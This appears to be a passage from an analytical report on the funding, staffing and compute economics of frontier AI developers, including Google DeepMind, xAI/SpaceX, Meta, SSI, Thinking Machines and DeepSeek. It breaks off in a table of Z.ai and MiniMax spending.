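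Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist and a Google employee for 27 years, left in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told the New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". Three other senior researchers joined him. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing, as Microsoft did for OpenAI, so Dean can use Google's resources without working there. It is too early to know whether leaving has given him more freedom.

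Others left for competitors. *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* (Puri, 2026) reported in June that Jumper and Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's joint leaders, were going to rival companies. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought Shazeer back from his own start-up, but he stayed less than two years. By August, Kavukcuoglu was the only joint leader still at Google.

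Equity may explain part of this. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares before their stock market listings, while Google's employees get stock in a company already worth trillions, which is unlikely to grow tenfold. OpenAI had a more severe version of this problem when it recruited as a nonprofit. The Straits Times also reports frustration with Google's competitive position, so money was probably not the only reason.

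### xAI gives up its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, with the purpose of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report.

xAI ended this status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was at that time suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. xAI also announced a $6 billion funding round that month, so investors may have asked for the change. They could not have needed it as a general rule, because Anthropic raised far more as a public benefit corporation. The episode shows how little the status protects a mission if the owners can remove it and nobody else has a vote.

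Control of xAI has since become even more concentrated. xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, SpaceX expected Musk to hold 82.4% of the votes afterwards. It described its AI mission as seeking the truth about the universe. With that share of the votes, Musk could protect the mission from impatient shareholders, but they could not outvote him if he abandoned it. OpenAI's other founders had refused to give him this kind of power in 2017.

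### Colossus, built in 122 days

xAI had no profitable owner during its first two and a half years, so it raised money from investors and spent much of it on data centres. In 2024 it opened the first part of Colossus, in Memphis, after 122 days of work inside an old factory. The first part of Colossus II took 91 days. SpaceX compares this with about two years for an ordinary new data centre of 100 megawatts, though reusing a building accounts for some of the time saved. The two sites now provide about one gigawatt.

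The speed helped xAI catch up, and by July 2025 it had completed the largest known training run, for Grok 4. In its prospectus, SpaceX cites Grok's results on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, as evidence that Grok reached the frontier within two years of its first release. SpaceX could choose a test that favored Grok, but few developers have come so close to the leaders so quickly.

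### What SpaceX spends on AI

SpaceX's accounts combine xAI with X and data-centre rentals. Benzinga puts the AI division's 2024 operating loss at $1.6 billion. The later figures come from the prospectus, reports on the second quarter by SiliconANGLE (2026) and ICT Business, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

| SpaceX's AI division, $ billion | Revenue | Operating loss | Capital spending |
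|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
| January–March 2026 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 7.7 |
| April–June 2026 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 7.6 | — | 16.4 |

The division's capital spending was $40 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is about three times the outside money Anthropic had used by the end of 2025, although much of the division's spending pays for chips that SpaceX rents to others.

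Unlike Google, SpaceX could not have covered these costs from its other businesses. In 2025 its Starlink satellite internet service and related businesses earned $7.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items. Their capital spending was $4.2 billion, which left about $3 billion. The AI division lost $1.2 billion on the same measure and had capital spending of $12.7 billion, so it needed about $14 billion, of which Starlink could have paid roughly a fifth.

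The merger therefore didn't solve xAI's funding problem, but it let xAI draw on a company whose shares investors were eager to buy. SpaceX held $15.9 billion in cash at the end of March 2026, down from $24.8 billion three months earlier, and had $29.1 billion of debt, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. It listed on 12 June and raised $85.7 billion, according to The Primer Desk, an unsigned financial analysis. That figure matches the prospectus's estimate if the banks bought all the extra shares offered to them. SpaceX also borrowed $25 billion by selling notes.

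*SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises* (Peers) reported that SpaceX used $16 billion in cash in the quarter it went public, more than twice its revenue. At that rate, the roughly $100 billion it held at the end of June would have lasted about a year and a half. By early August, worries about spending had helped cut the share price to about half its June peak of $211, according to Fortune (2026). That would put it below the expected offer price of $135.

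In the next quarter, SpaceX made its first operating profit as a listed company, $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from Starlink and related services. The AI and space divisions together therefore made about $0.4 billion. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that analysts still expect total capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028. SpaceX would have to borrow heavily or sell more shares unless the AI division's revenue keeps growing quickly, and most of that revenue now seems to come from its rivals.

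### Renting chips to competitors

Since May 2026 SpaceX has rented data centre capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under its original agreements. Google pays another $920 million a month, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. If both paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, their rent came to $6.5 billion, or 86% of the AI division's revenue. This is a rough estimate because SpaceX doesn't publish the split.

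Weak demand for Grok is one explanation. An analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) estimated in May that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion. The gap in compute was much smaller, as xAI had about half as much as Anthropic at the end of 2025. In Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook described Colossus as having more capacity than Grok's users ever needed.

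Advisor Perspectives' *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software* (2026) reports that Grok used only 11% of the site's computing power. This could mean either that most of the chips stood idle or that they ran at 11% of their theoretical speed. In the second case, the fair comparison is with the usual 30–50%, not 100%.

Colossus was also hard to use for training because it contains three generations of Nvidia chips. Chips that train a model together must all finish each step before any can begin the next, so the faster ones wait for the slower ones. The mix matters much less for serving customers, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses Colossus to serve customers, and that Colossus II has only one generation of chips. By building Colossus quickly with whatever chips were available, xAI may have made it worse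 for training.

Musk's simpler account can't be the whole explanation. Willison quotes him as writing that he was happy to lease Colossus because xAI had already moved its training to Colossus II. But Anthropic's agreements cover about 325,000 chips across the two sites, and Colossus has only about 220,000. Unless SpaceX has since added many more there, Anthropic is also using at least 100,000 chips at Colossus II, where xAI is training its next model.

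SpaceX says it has enough computing capacity left for its own models and can take the rented capacity back later. The rent also improved its accounts just before the listing. For an owner that wants a return, renting the chips to Anthropic may be a better use of them than training Grok. If so, SpaceX faces the same choice as Google, and both have decided to supply a competitor of their own laboratory.

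SpaceX also agreed to buy Cursor, a popular programming tool, for $60 billion in shares, to make up for what Grok lacks. In its prospectus, SpaceX said it valued Cursor's customers and the data that programmers generate as they work, which could help train Grok. The listing made the purchase easier because Cursor's owners would be able to sell the shares they received.

### How much the money bought

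At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind had about two and a half times as much compute as xAI. Its owner's yearly budget for data centres and equipment is now about three times that of SpaceX, which owns xAI. Google DeepMind's models are also stronger. This comparison might suggest that better-funded laboratories build stronger models, but it covers only two laboratories.

Anthropic's record complicates that conclusion. It had less compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 and rented nearly all of it, yet by November 2026 it had the highest-ranked public model. Google's difficulties in the summer seem to have come from slow decisions, low morale and departures, which its budget had not prevented. xAI also had trouble keeping people. According to press reports in February 2026, half of its twelve founders had left.

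Still, xAI went from nothing to near the frontier in about two years, which would have been impossible without billions of dollars. Its experience supports the claim that a developer needs a lot of capital to compete, but not that capital is enough. Chips are also easier to transfer than people who make this argument often assume. Once SpaceX had built Colossus, the developer with the most use for it could rent it, so a laboratory with good models and paying customers did not need to own the hardware.

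DeepMind already had some of the world's best researchers when Google bought it, and Musk recruited xAI's founders from places such as DeepMind and OpenAI, so neither case shows what money can do without talent.

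## Meta, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines: what talent costs and what it can replace

In 2025 Meta tried to return to the frontier by hiring its competitors' researchers. It had plenty of chips and a very profitable advertising business to pay for more. Around the same time, investors put billions of dollars into Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, two start-ups with famous founders, small teams and far less compute. These cases help separate the contribution of researchers from that of chips, and give some idea of what a developer without shares to offer would have to pay researchers.

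### Staff numbers and pay

Frontier developers were small until recently. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026, though many of them sell or support its products. Fortune gave the number as 2,500 in June, so either Anthropic doubled its staff in four months or that figure was out of date. Fried reports that Anthropic's revenue over the previous year was $6.6 million per employee, slightly below Nvidia's $7.2 million.

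Anthropic's personnel costs for the third quarter of 2026 work out to about $1.3 million a year per employee, of which roughly $830,000 is stock and $460,000 is salary, benefits and other costs. This is consistent with Fortune (2026), which mentions base salaries above $400,000. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average stock compensation in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee, across some 4,000 employees.

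| Developer | Staff | Average yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2016 | 52 | About $140,000, including benefits |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 4,000 | $1.5 million in stock, plus salary |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | 5,300 | $1.3 million, including $0.8 million in stock |

The 2016 figures come from OpenAI's nonprofit tax filing, which reports a little over $7 million in pay and benefits. Many of the 52 joined during the year, so the average for a full year would be higher. Two of the best-known researchers together received more than a third of the total. Ilya Sutskever received over $1.9 million, and Ian Goodfellow, who started only in March, received over $800,000. Sutskever later said he had turned down offers worth several times as much.

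So a nonprofit could hire one of the most sought-after people in the field, mostly with cash. But it was paying only two stars, and its total spending that year was less than Anthropic now spends on staff in a day.

### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and many developers found them disappointing. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. That is more than the outside money Anthropic used in its first five years. Meta also got a stake in a working business, so the price wasn't purely a hiring cost. But Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, soon moved work elsewhere, which made the stake less valuable.

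Sam Altman said that month that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few people in senior roles could expect anything similar. Both accounts could be true, though Altman had a reason to make the offers sound absurd and Bosworth to make them sound rare. The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal put it at up to $1.5 billion over six years, which Meta called inaccurate. Tulloch refused at first but joined Meta in October.

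Such offers make more sense when compared with Meta's spending on equipment. A researcher paid $1.5 billion over six years costs $250 million a year, about 0.4% of the $65 billion that Meta had planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Meta would get its money back if the researcher made that equipment half a percent more useful. The more a developer spends on chips, the more it can justify paying the people who decide how to use them, so the two costs tend to rise together.

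Meta hired several dozen people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Apple and others, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT and became the unit's chief scientist, but at least two recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI teams, and the next month Yann LeCun, its most eminent AI scientist, announced that he was leaving to start a company. In September 2026 a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after a year, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026).

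Meta had lost people before the campaign too. *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) reports that by August 2025 only three of the 14 people who wrote Meta's first Llama paper still worked there.

Meta's hiring campaign has not put it in the lead; the models at the top of Artificial Analysis's rankings in autumn 2026 came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation, because Meta ended 2025 with almost as much compute as Anthropic. Perhaps a group of expensive individuals takes years to become a productive team, or perhaps much of a laboratory's knowledge is in its tools and records, which new recruits can't bring with them. One company's experience isn't enough to show which explanation is right, but it suggests that a developer needs an effective organisation as well as talented individuals, and that it can't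 acquire one by hiring people individually from its rivals.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, or SSI, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to build a safe superintelligence without releasing any products along the way, so that commercial pressure would not distract it. In 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion. The press reported that spring that it had about 20 employees, which put the valuation at about $1.6 billion per employee. Meta tried to buy SSI, failed, and then hired its chief executive, Gross.

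In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever argued that SSI, which had raised roughly $3 billion, was much closer to larger developers in resources for research than in total budget. Larger developers use much of their compute to serve customers, and many of their staff work on products. He was right that total budgets exaggerate the gap, but it was still wide. Anthropic's research compute for 2025 alone cost about $4.1 billion, more than SSI had raised since its founding.

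In July 2026 SSI announced an investment from Nvidia that would let it increase its compute tenfold within twelve months. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," SSI wrote, as quoted in Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Levy added that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer". Neither company disclosed the sum, but Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) puts it at $5 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, slightly less than the two reported sums combined.

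SSI is the best available test of whether a small team can manage without the leaders' budgets, and so far it suggests that one can do so only for a while. It did two years of research on a few billion dollars, which is within reach of the very largest philanthropists, then concluded that it needed much more compute to find out whether its ideas worked at scale. Outsiders can't judge those ideas, because SSI had no product or revenue when Nvidia invested. Nvidia's decision is some evidence in their favor, since it got an unusual look at the research beforehand. But Nvidia also had a business reason to invest, because SSI had mainly used Google's chips, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*.

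Because SSI refuses to sell products, it also depends more on investors. Anthropic can now pay for research from sales, whereas SSI has to persuade investors to fund each increase in compute. Globes reported in August that SSI might soon present a language model. If SSI starts selling one, it will become more like the product companies it set out to differ from.

### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 and raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before releasing anything. Unlike SSI, the company has released products early, starting with Tinker, which lets businesses adapt existing models to their own needs. In June 2026 Murati showed what she called interaction models and argued that AI has too few structural checks, according to *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026).

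The company's first general model, Inkling, followed in July. It has 975 billion parameters, and anyone can download and modify it. Thinking Machines admits that Inkling isn't the best model available (Constantin, 2026, *Thinking Machines Inkling*). In the company's own tests, it scored below the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI and some Chinese ones (董, *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*). Thinking Machines based Inkling's design on DeepSeek-V3 and refined the model with data generated by another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. A small team could therefore build a large, capable model in about a year and a half, partly by using what others had published, but it did not reach the frontier.

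The start-up also lost many of the people its investors had paid for. Tulloch went to Meta, and in January 2026 two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI. By November a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

This did not deter investors. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, more than three times the 2025 figure. Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026) reported that the planned round had grown from at least $1 billion to $5–6 billion, of which Nvidia would supply about half. If investors valued only the individual researchers, losing a third of them should have lowered the price. Investors may instead value Murati, the finished models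 or a place in a fashionable industry, and Nvidia gains a customer for its chips.

### Do researchers need equity?

Equity clearly helps with recruitment. When OpenAI opened itself to investors in 2019, one reason it gave was that it could then offer staff a stake. A stronger claim is that only equity will attract leading AI researchers, so a nonprofit can't compete for them at all.

Supporters of mission-driven hiring often point to Anthropic. Jackson cites a finding that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, although Anthropic did not match Meta's largest offers. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*, Anthropic's recruiters attribute this retention to belief in the mission, and one says the company is comfortable rejecting top candidates who don't share it.

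But those early employees also held shares that were rising very fast in value, and employees who leave early usually give up the shares they have not yet earned. That gave them a good reason to stay even if they didn't care about the mission. SignalFire invests in start-ups and the recruiters were promoting their employer, so neither had much reason to emphasize this.

Pay is another test of the claim. If Anthropic's staff were giving up money for the mission, the company should be able to pay less than its rivals, but its average of $1.3 million a year doesn't look like a discount. Anthropic might also have to pay a premium because it hires from the smaller group of researchers who worry about safety. This could offset any pay cut they would accept, and average pay isn't enough to separate the two effects.

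According to Fortune, Dario Amodei has worried that very large payouts could make it harder for Anthropic to keep people who are there for the mission. He said in February 2026 that he spends a third or more of his time on the company's culture.

Resignations are better evidence because they can show people giving something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team there, left for Anthropic the same year and complained publicly that his team had struggled to get compute. Both cared about things other than money. Leike's complaint also shows why a nonprofit with a good mission but few chips might still lose researchers like him, who need compute for their work.

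Other moves are harder to interpret. The VC Corner's *Anthropic Just Hired a Nobel Laureate, an OpenAI Co-Founder* describes how Andrej Karpathy and John Jumper joined Anthropic in 2026, along with Jelani Nelson, who was head of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley. They may have preferred its mission, models or staff, but the company was also about to list its shares.

The evidence suggests that mission affects which well-paying employer people choose, and that a few will sacrifice a great deal for it. There is little sign that hundreds of leading researchers would work for a small fraction of the market rate, but a nonprofit wouldn't need them to. Paying 100 researchers $1.3 million each in cash would cost $130 million a year, plus about $6 million for the 21% tax that American nonprofits owe on pay above $1 million. A large foundation could afford that. It couldn't offer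 shares, with their small chance of a fortune, or match an offer like the one Tulloch received. It could probably still assemble a strong team, though paying for the team's compute would be much harder.

### How economists measure substitution

Such a team could make up for having fewer chips only if good researchers can replace enough compute. A clever researcher might answer a question with one small experiment instead of ten large ones. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and researchers can find that out only by testing them in large models.

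Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with a standard formula:

> F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is research compute and L is researchers' labour. The weight γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

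Suppose Tern, the invented developer, starts with one unit of each input and γ is 0.5, so that F is 1. Tern then increases its number of researchers tenfold but buys no more chips. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and F becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 1.8. If σ is 2, the exponent is ½, and F becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.

| σ | Research with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With no limit on researchers |
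|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, Tern can't double its research by hiring alone. The table would look the same if Tern bought chips and hired nobody, which is closer to Meta's position before its hiring campaign.

Nobody can observe F, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from what developers buy. A developer that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute:

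> ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, such a developer will use 100 times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2, but only about three times as much when σ is 0.5.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, so researchers and compute look like strong substitutes. A second model, which assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the current frontier model rather than just compute, gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that neither input can replace the other.

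If compute became ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay and developers responded by using 300 times as much of it per researcher, the baseline model would give a σ of about 2.5, because use rose far more than the price fell. But if frontier models also grew 300-fold, each researcher could run only as many frontier-scale experiments as before, and each experiment would cost 30 times as much relative to a researcher's pay. Developers that still bought the same number per researcher must have no good alternative, so σ would be zero.

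The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they want to know from small models or have to test ideas near full size. If small models are enough, the growth of the frontier model doesn't matter much, and the baseline is the better description. Otherwise, the frontier-experiments model is better.

The data don't show which model is right. The baseline model uses better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, adding the size of frontier training runs should not have changed its result. The frontier-experiments model has a more serious weakness because they had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was one-third of training compute in every case, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, and they acknowledge that this fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute that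 year went to experiments, so one-third is probably far too low. The error would not matter if the true fraction had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

The baseline σ is also less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe all their checks as giving similar results. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. A σ of 0.89 would change the conclusion, because it would narrowly make compute and labour complements. Their headcounts also include sales and office staff, and wages for many of the years are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites.

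Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, compute for experiments and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu on the possibility that experiments limit progress, but does not model it.

At least at the frontier, developers have acted somewhat more as if talent and compute were complements than substitutes. SSI had a small team of exceptional people and still asked for ten times the compute, while Meta had the compute and offered enormous sums for people. Both acted as if they needed the input they lacked. But both also had more money than most developers, so they may have sought more of both inputs because that was easier than finding out which one mattered.

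### What researchers said in 2022

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and published the results in 2023. More respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, as a limit on which projects they took on, and as a priority for extra funding. They also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. *Resource Democratization*, a peer-reviewed version by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues with more than 500 responses, reports the same pattern.

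CSET ran the survey in June and July 2022, according to its *Compute Survey 2022*, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Most AI researchers also work on far smaller projects than a frontier model. But the respondents who used the most compute worried most about not having enough and more often wanted to spend extra money on it. So even in 2022, the people whose work most resembled frontier development gave the answer that best supports the capital argument.

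### Agents that do research work

AI agents may change the balance between talent and compute, because they turn compute into a kind of labour. OpenAI measured its own use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). The median member of its research organisation used few agents at the start of 2026, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth a day. In total, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked.

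Over 250 working days, the median of $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, about an eighth of what an average Anthropic employee costs. At $7,000 a day, it comes to $1.75 million, more than the employee costs. These figures use customer prices, which include a margin, so OpenAI's own cost is lower. But Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about once a month. Three more doublings after mid-August would bring the median to $4,800 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Willison notes that spending rose steeply in late July and guesses that this was when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, better models make researchers want more compute.

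A three-person team at OpenAI ran about 100 agents for $1.3 million a month, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. That is $13,000 a month per agent, which a cheaper setup would cut to about $3,000. Both figures are far below the $107,000 a month that Anthropic pays for an average employee, but the agents can't yet do the same job.

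OpenAI describes its best system as an intern. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and planning accounts for very little of what agents produce. Over the previous six months, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, which could be because agents were removing a shortage of labour or because OpenAI's supply of compute had grown a great deal.

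OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, developers could run as many of these researchers as their chips allow. If labour and compute are complements, the extra researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish, as in the lower rows of the table for Tern. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Even if labour and compute are substitutes, developers would still need compute to run the automated researchers.

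Either way, a developer would need fewer people and more chips. A nonprofit can't offer shares to hundreds of researchers, but that would matter less because a small team could direct the agents. Its inability to sell shares to investors would become a bigger disadvantage, because spending would shift from employees, whom developers now pay partly in stock, to suppliers, who expect cash.

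## DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax: strong models on smaller budgets

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched the reasoning model OpenAI had announced four months earlier, and American share prices fell sharply. DeepSeek had already reported that training V3, the model on which it built R1, cost $5.6 million. OpenAI's early donors could have paid for two dozen such runs. If that figure were the full cost of a model near the frontier, the second step of the capital argument would fail.

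### How DeepSeek arrived at $5.6 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.788 million chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek priced each hour at $2, for a total of $5.576 million (*Buy versus Build an LLM*, 2026). The $2 is an assumed rent, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu use for Chinese developers, the same run would cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

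The number of chip-hours is believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), because it activates only a few of its many specialised parts at a time. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the run needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 15% of the figure for GPT-4. To finish in 2.788 million chip-hours, the chips had to run at about a third of their theoretical 16-bit speed, which is normal. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different formula and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data, but anyone can count the parameters, since DeepSeek published the model.

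DeepSeek also stated plainly that the figure covers only V3's official training and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that the public reaction mostly missed this. The figure should therefore be compared with the cost of another model's final run. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, which makes V3 several times cheaper to train than a leading American model from six months earlier. That is impressive, but the gap is much smaller than the one between V3's figure and the billions that Anthropic had raised.

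### The rest of DeepSeek's hardware

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading and bought 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021. High-Flyer made DeepSeek a separate company in May 2023 and funded it, because outside investors saw no business model. Patel and colleagues estimate that by January 2025 the two companies shared about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. V3's cluster had about 4% as many chips.

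| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| V3's final training, at $2 per chip-hour | $5.6 million |
| Buying V3's 2,048 chips, at the H100's price of $34,000 | $70 million |
| DeepSeek's spending on hardware over its history | More than $500 million |
| All the servers available to DeepSeek | About $1.6 billion |
| Operating those servers | $944 million |

The last three rows are outside estimates that are hard to check because the chip count comes from a proprietary model. They also overstate what V3 required, since High-Flyer used some of the chips for trading and DeepSeek used others to serve customers and develop later models. But even the second row is more than twelve times the headline figure, and a new developer without a wealthy parent company would have had to rent chips or pay that amount.

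Which chips DeepSeek used is also disputed. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after export controls banned their sale to China, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

DeepSeek had about 150 employees, and it did not save money by underpaying its researchers. It reportedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million, about what Anthropic now spends on an average employee in a year.

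### R1 for another $294,000

In September 2025 DeepSeek published the cost of turning V3 into R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 41,000 chip-hours for R1 itself, 5,000 for creating training examples and 101,000 for R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by trial and error. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3.

This count also leaves out DeepSeek's early tests of the method, which used A100s and a 30-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek scaled up only when the results looked promising. Still, the disclosure counts against one claim. *DeepSeek Debates* took the missing figure as a sign that R1 had needed more chips than DeepSeek wanted to admit. The published runs used 512 chips, so either the suspicion was wrong or most of the computing went into work that the table doesn't cover.

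R1 was cheap partly because of its timing. Patel and colleagues argue that training models to reason was then a new technique, and small amounts of computing still brought large gains. They expected catching up to take longer as the leading developers learned to scale the technique.

### Later models and outside money

DeepSeek's latest major release, V4, continues the same approach at a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, this initial training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3 but less than half as much as GPT-4. It would cost about $16 million at V3's speed and hourly rate. That estimate excludes the later stages, in which DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and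 then taught a single model to imitate all of them.

DeepSeek has also reduced the cost of serving its models. When working with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro uses 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and a tenth as much memory to store earlier text.

Until 2026, DeepSeek was the best counterexample to the argument that frontier developers need outside capital. It had no outside shareholders, it published its models for anyone to use, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with money he had made elsewhere. In 2026 it began raising money. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang kept control of the company by leading the first large round himself. He repeatedly told investors that DeepSeek would keep pursuing artificial general intelligence.

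DeepSeek had raised a second round by November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports, based on company records, that the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek, at a valuation of about $91.7 billion. They include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and two state-owned telephone companies. DeepSeek has not confirmed how much it raised, but press reports put the amount at 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.7 billion, which is consistent with the stake and valuation.

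That is more than the roughly $13 billion of outside money that Anthropic used before its customers covered its costs. DeepSeek may not have needed that much. Its original target was less than half as large, and it reportedly increased the target because demand was overwhelming. But a developer famous for its low costs, with a founder who could pay for them, still chose to take this much money from investors. Yicai Global notes that attention has now turned to whether DeepSeek can deliver commercial results for those investors.

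### What the prospectuses of Z.ai and MiniMax contain

Two other Chinese developers have published much better accounts of their spending. Z.ai makes the GLM language models, and MiniMax makes language models and a video generator called Hailuo. Both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI extracted the spending figures from their prospectuses.

| $ million | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
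|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
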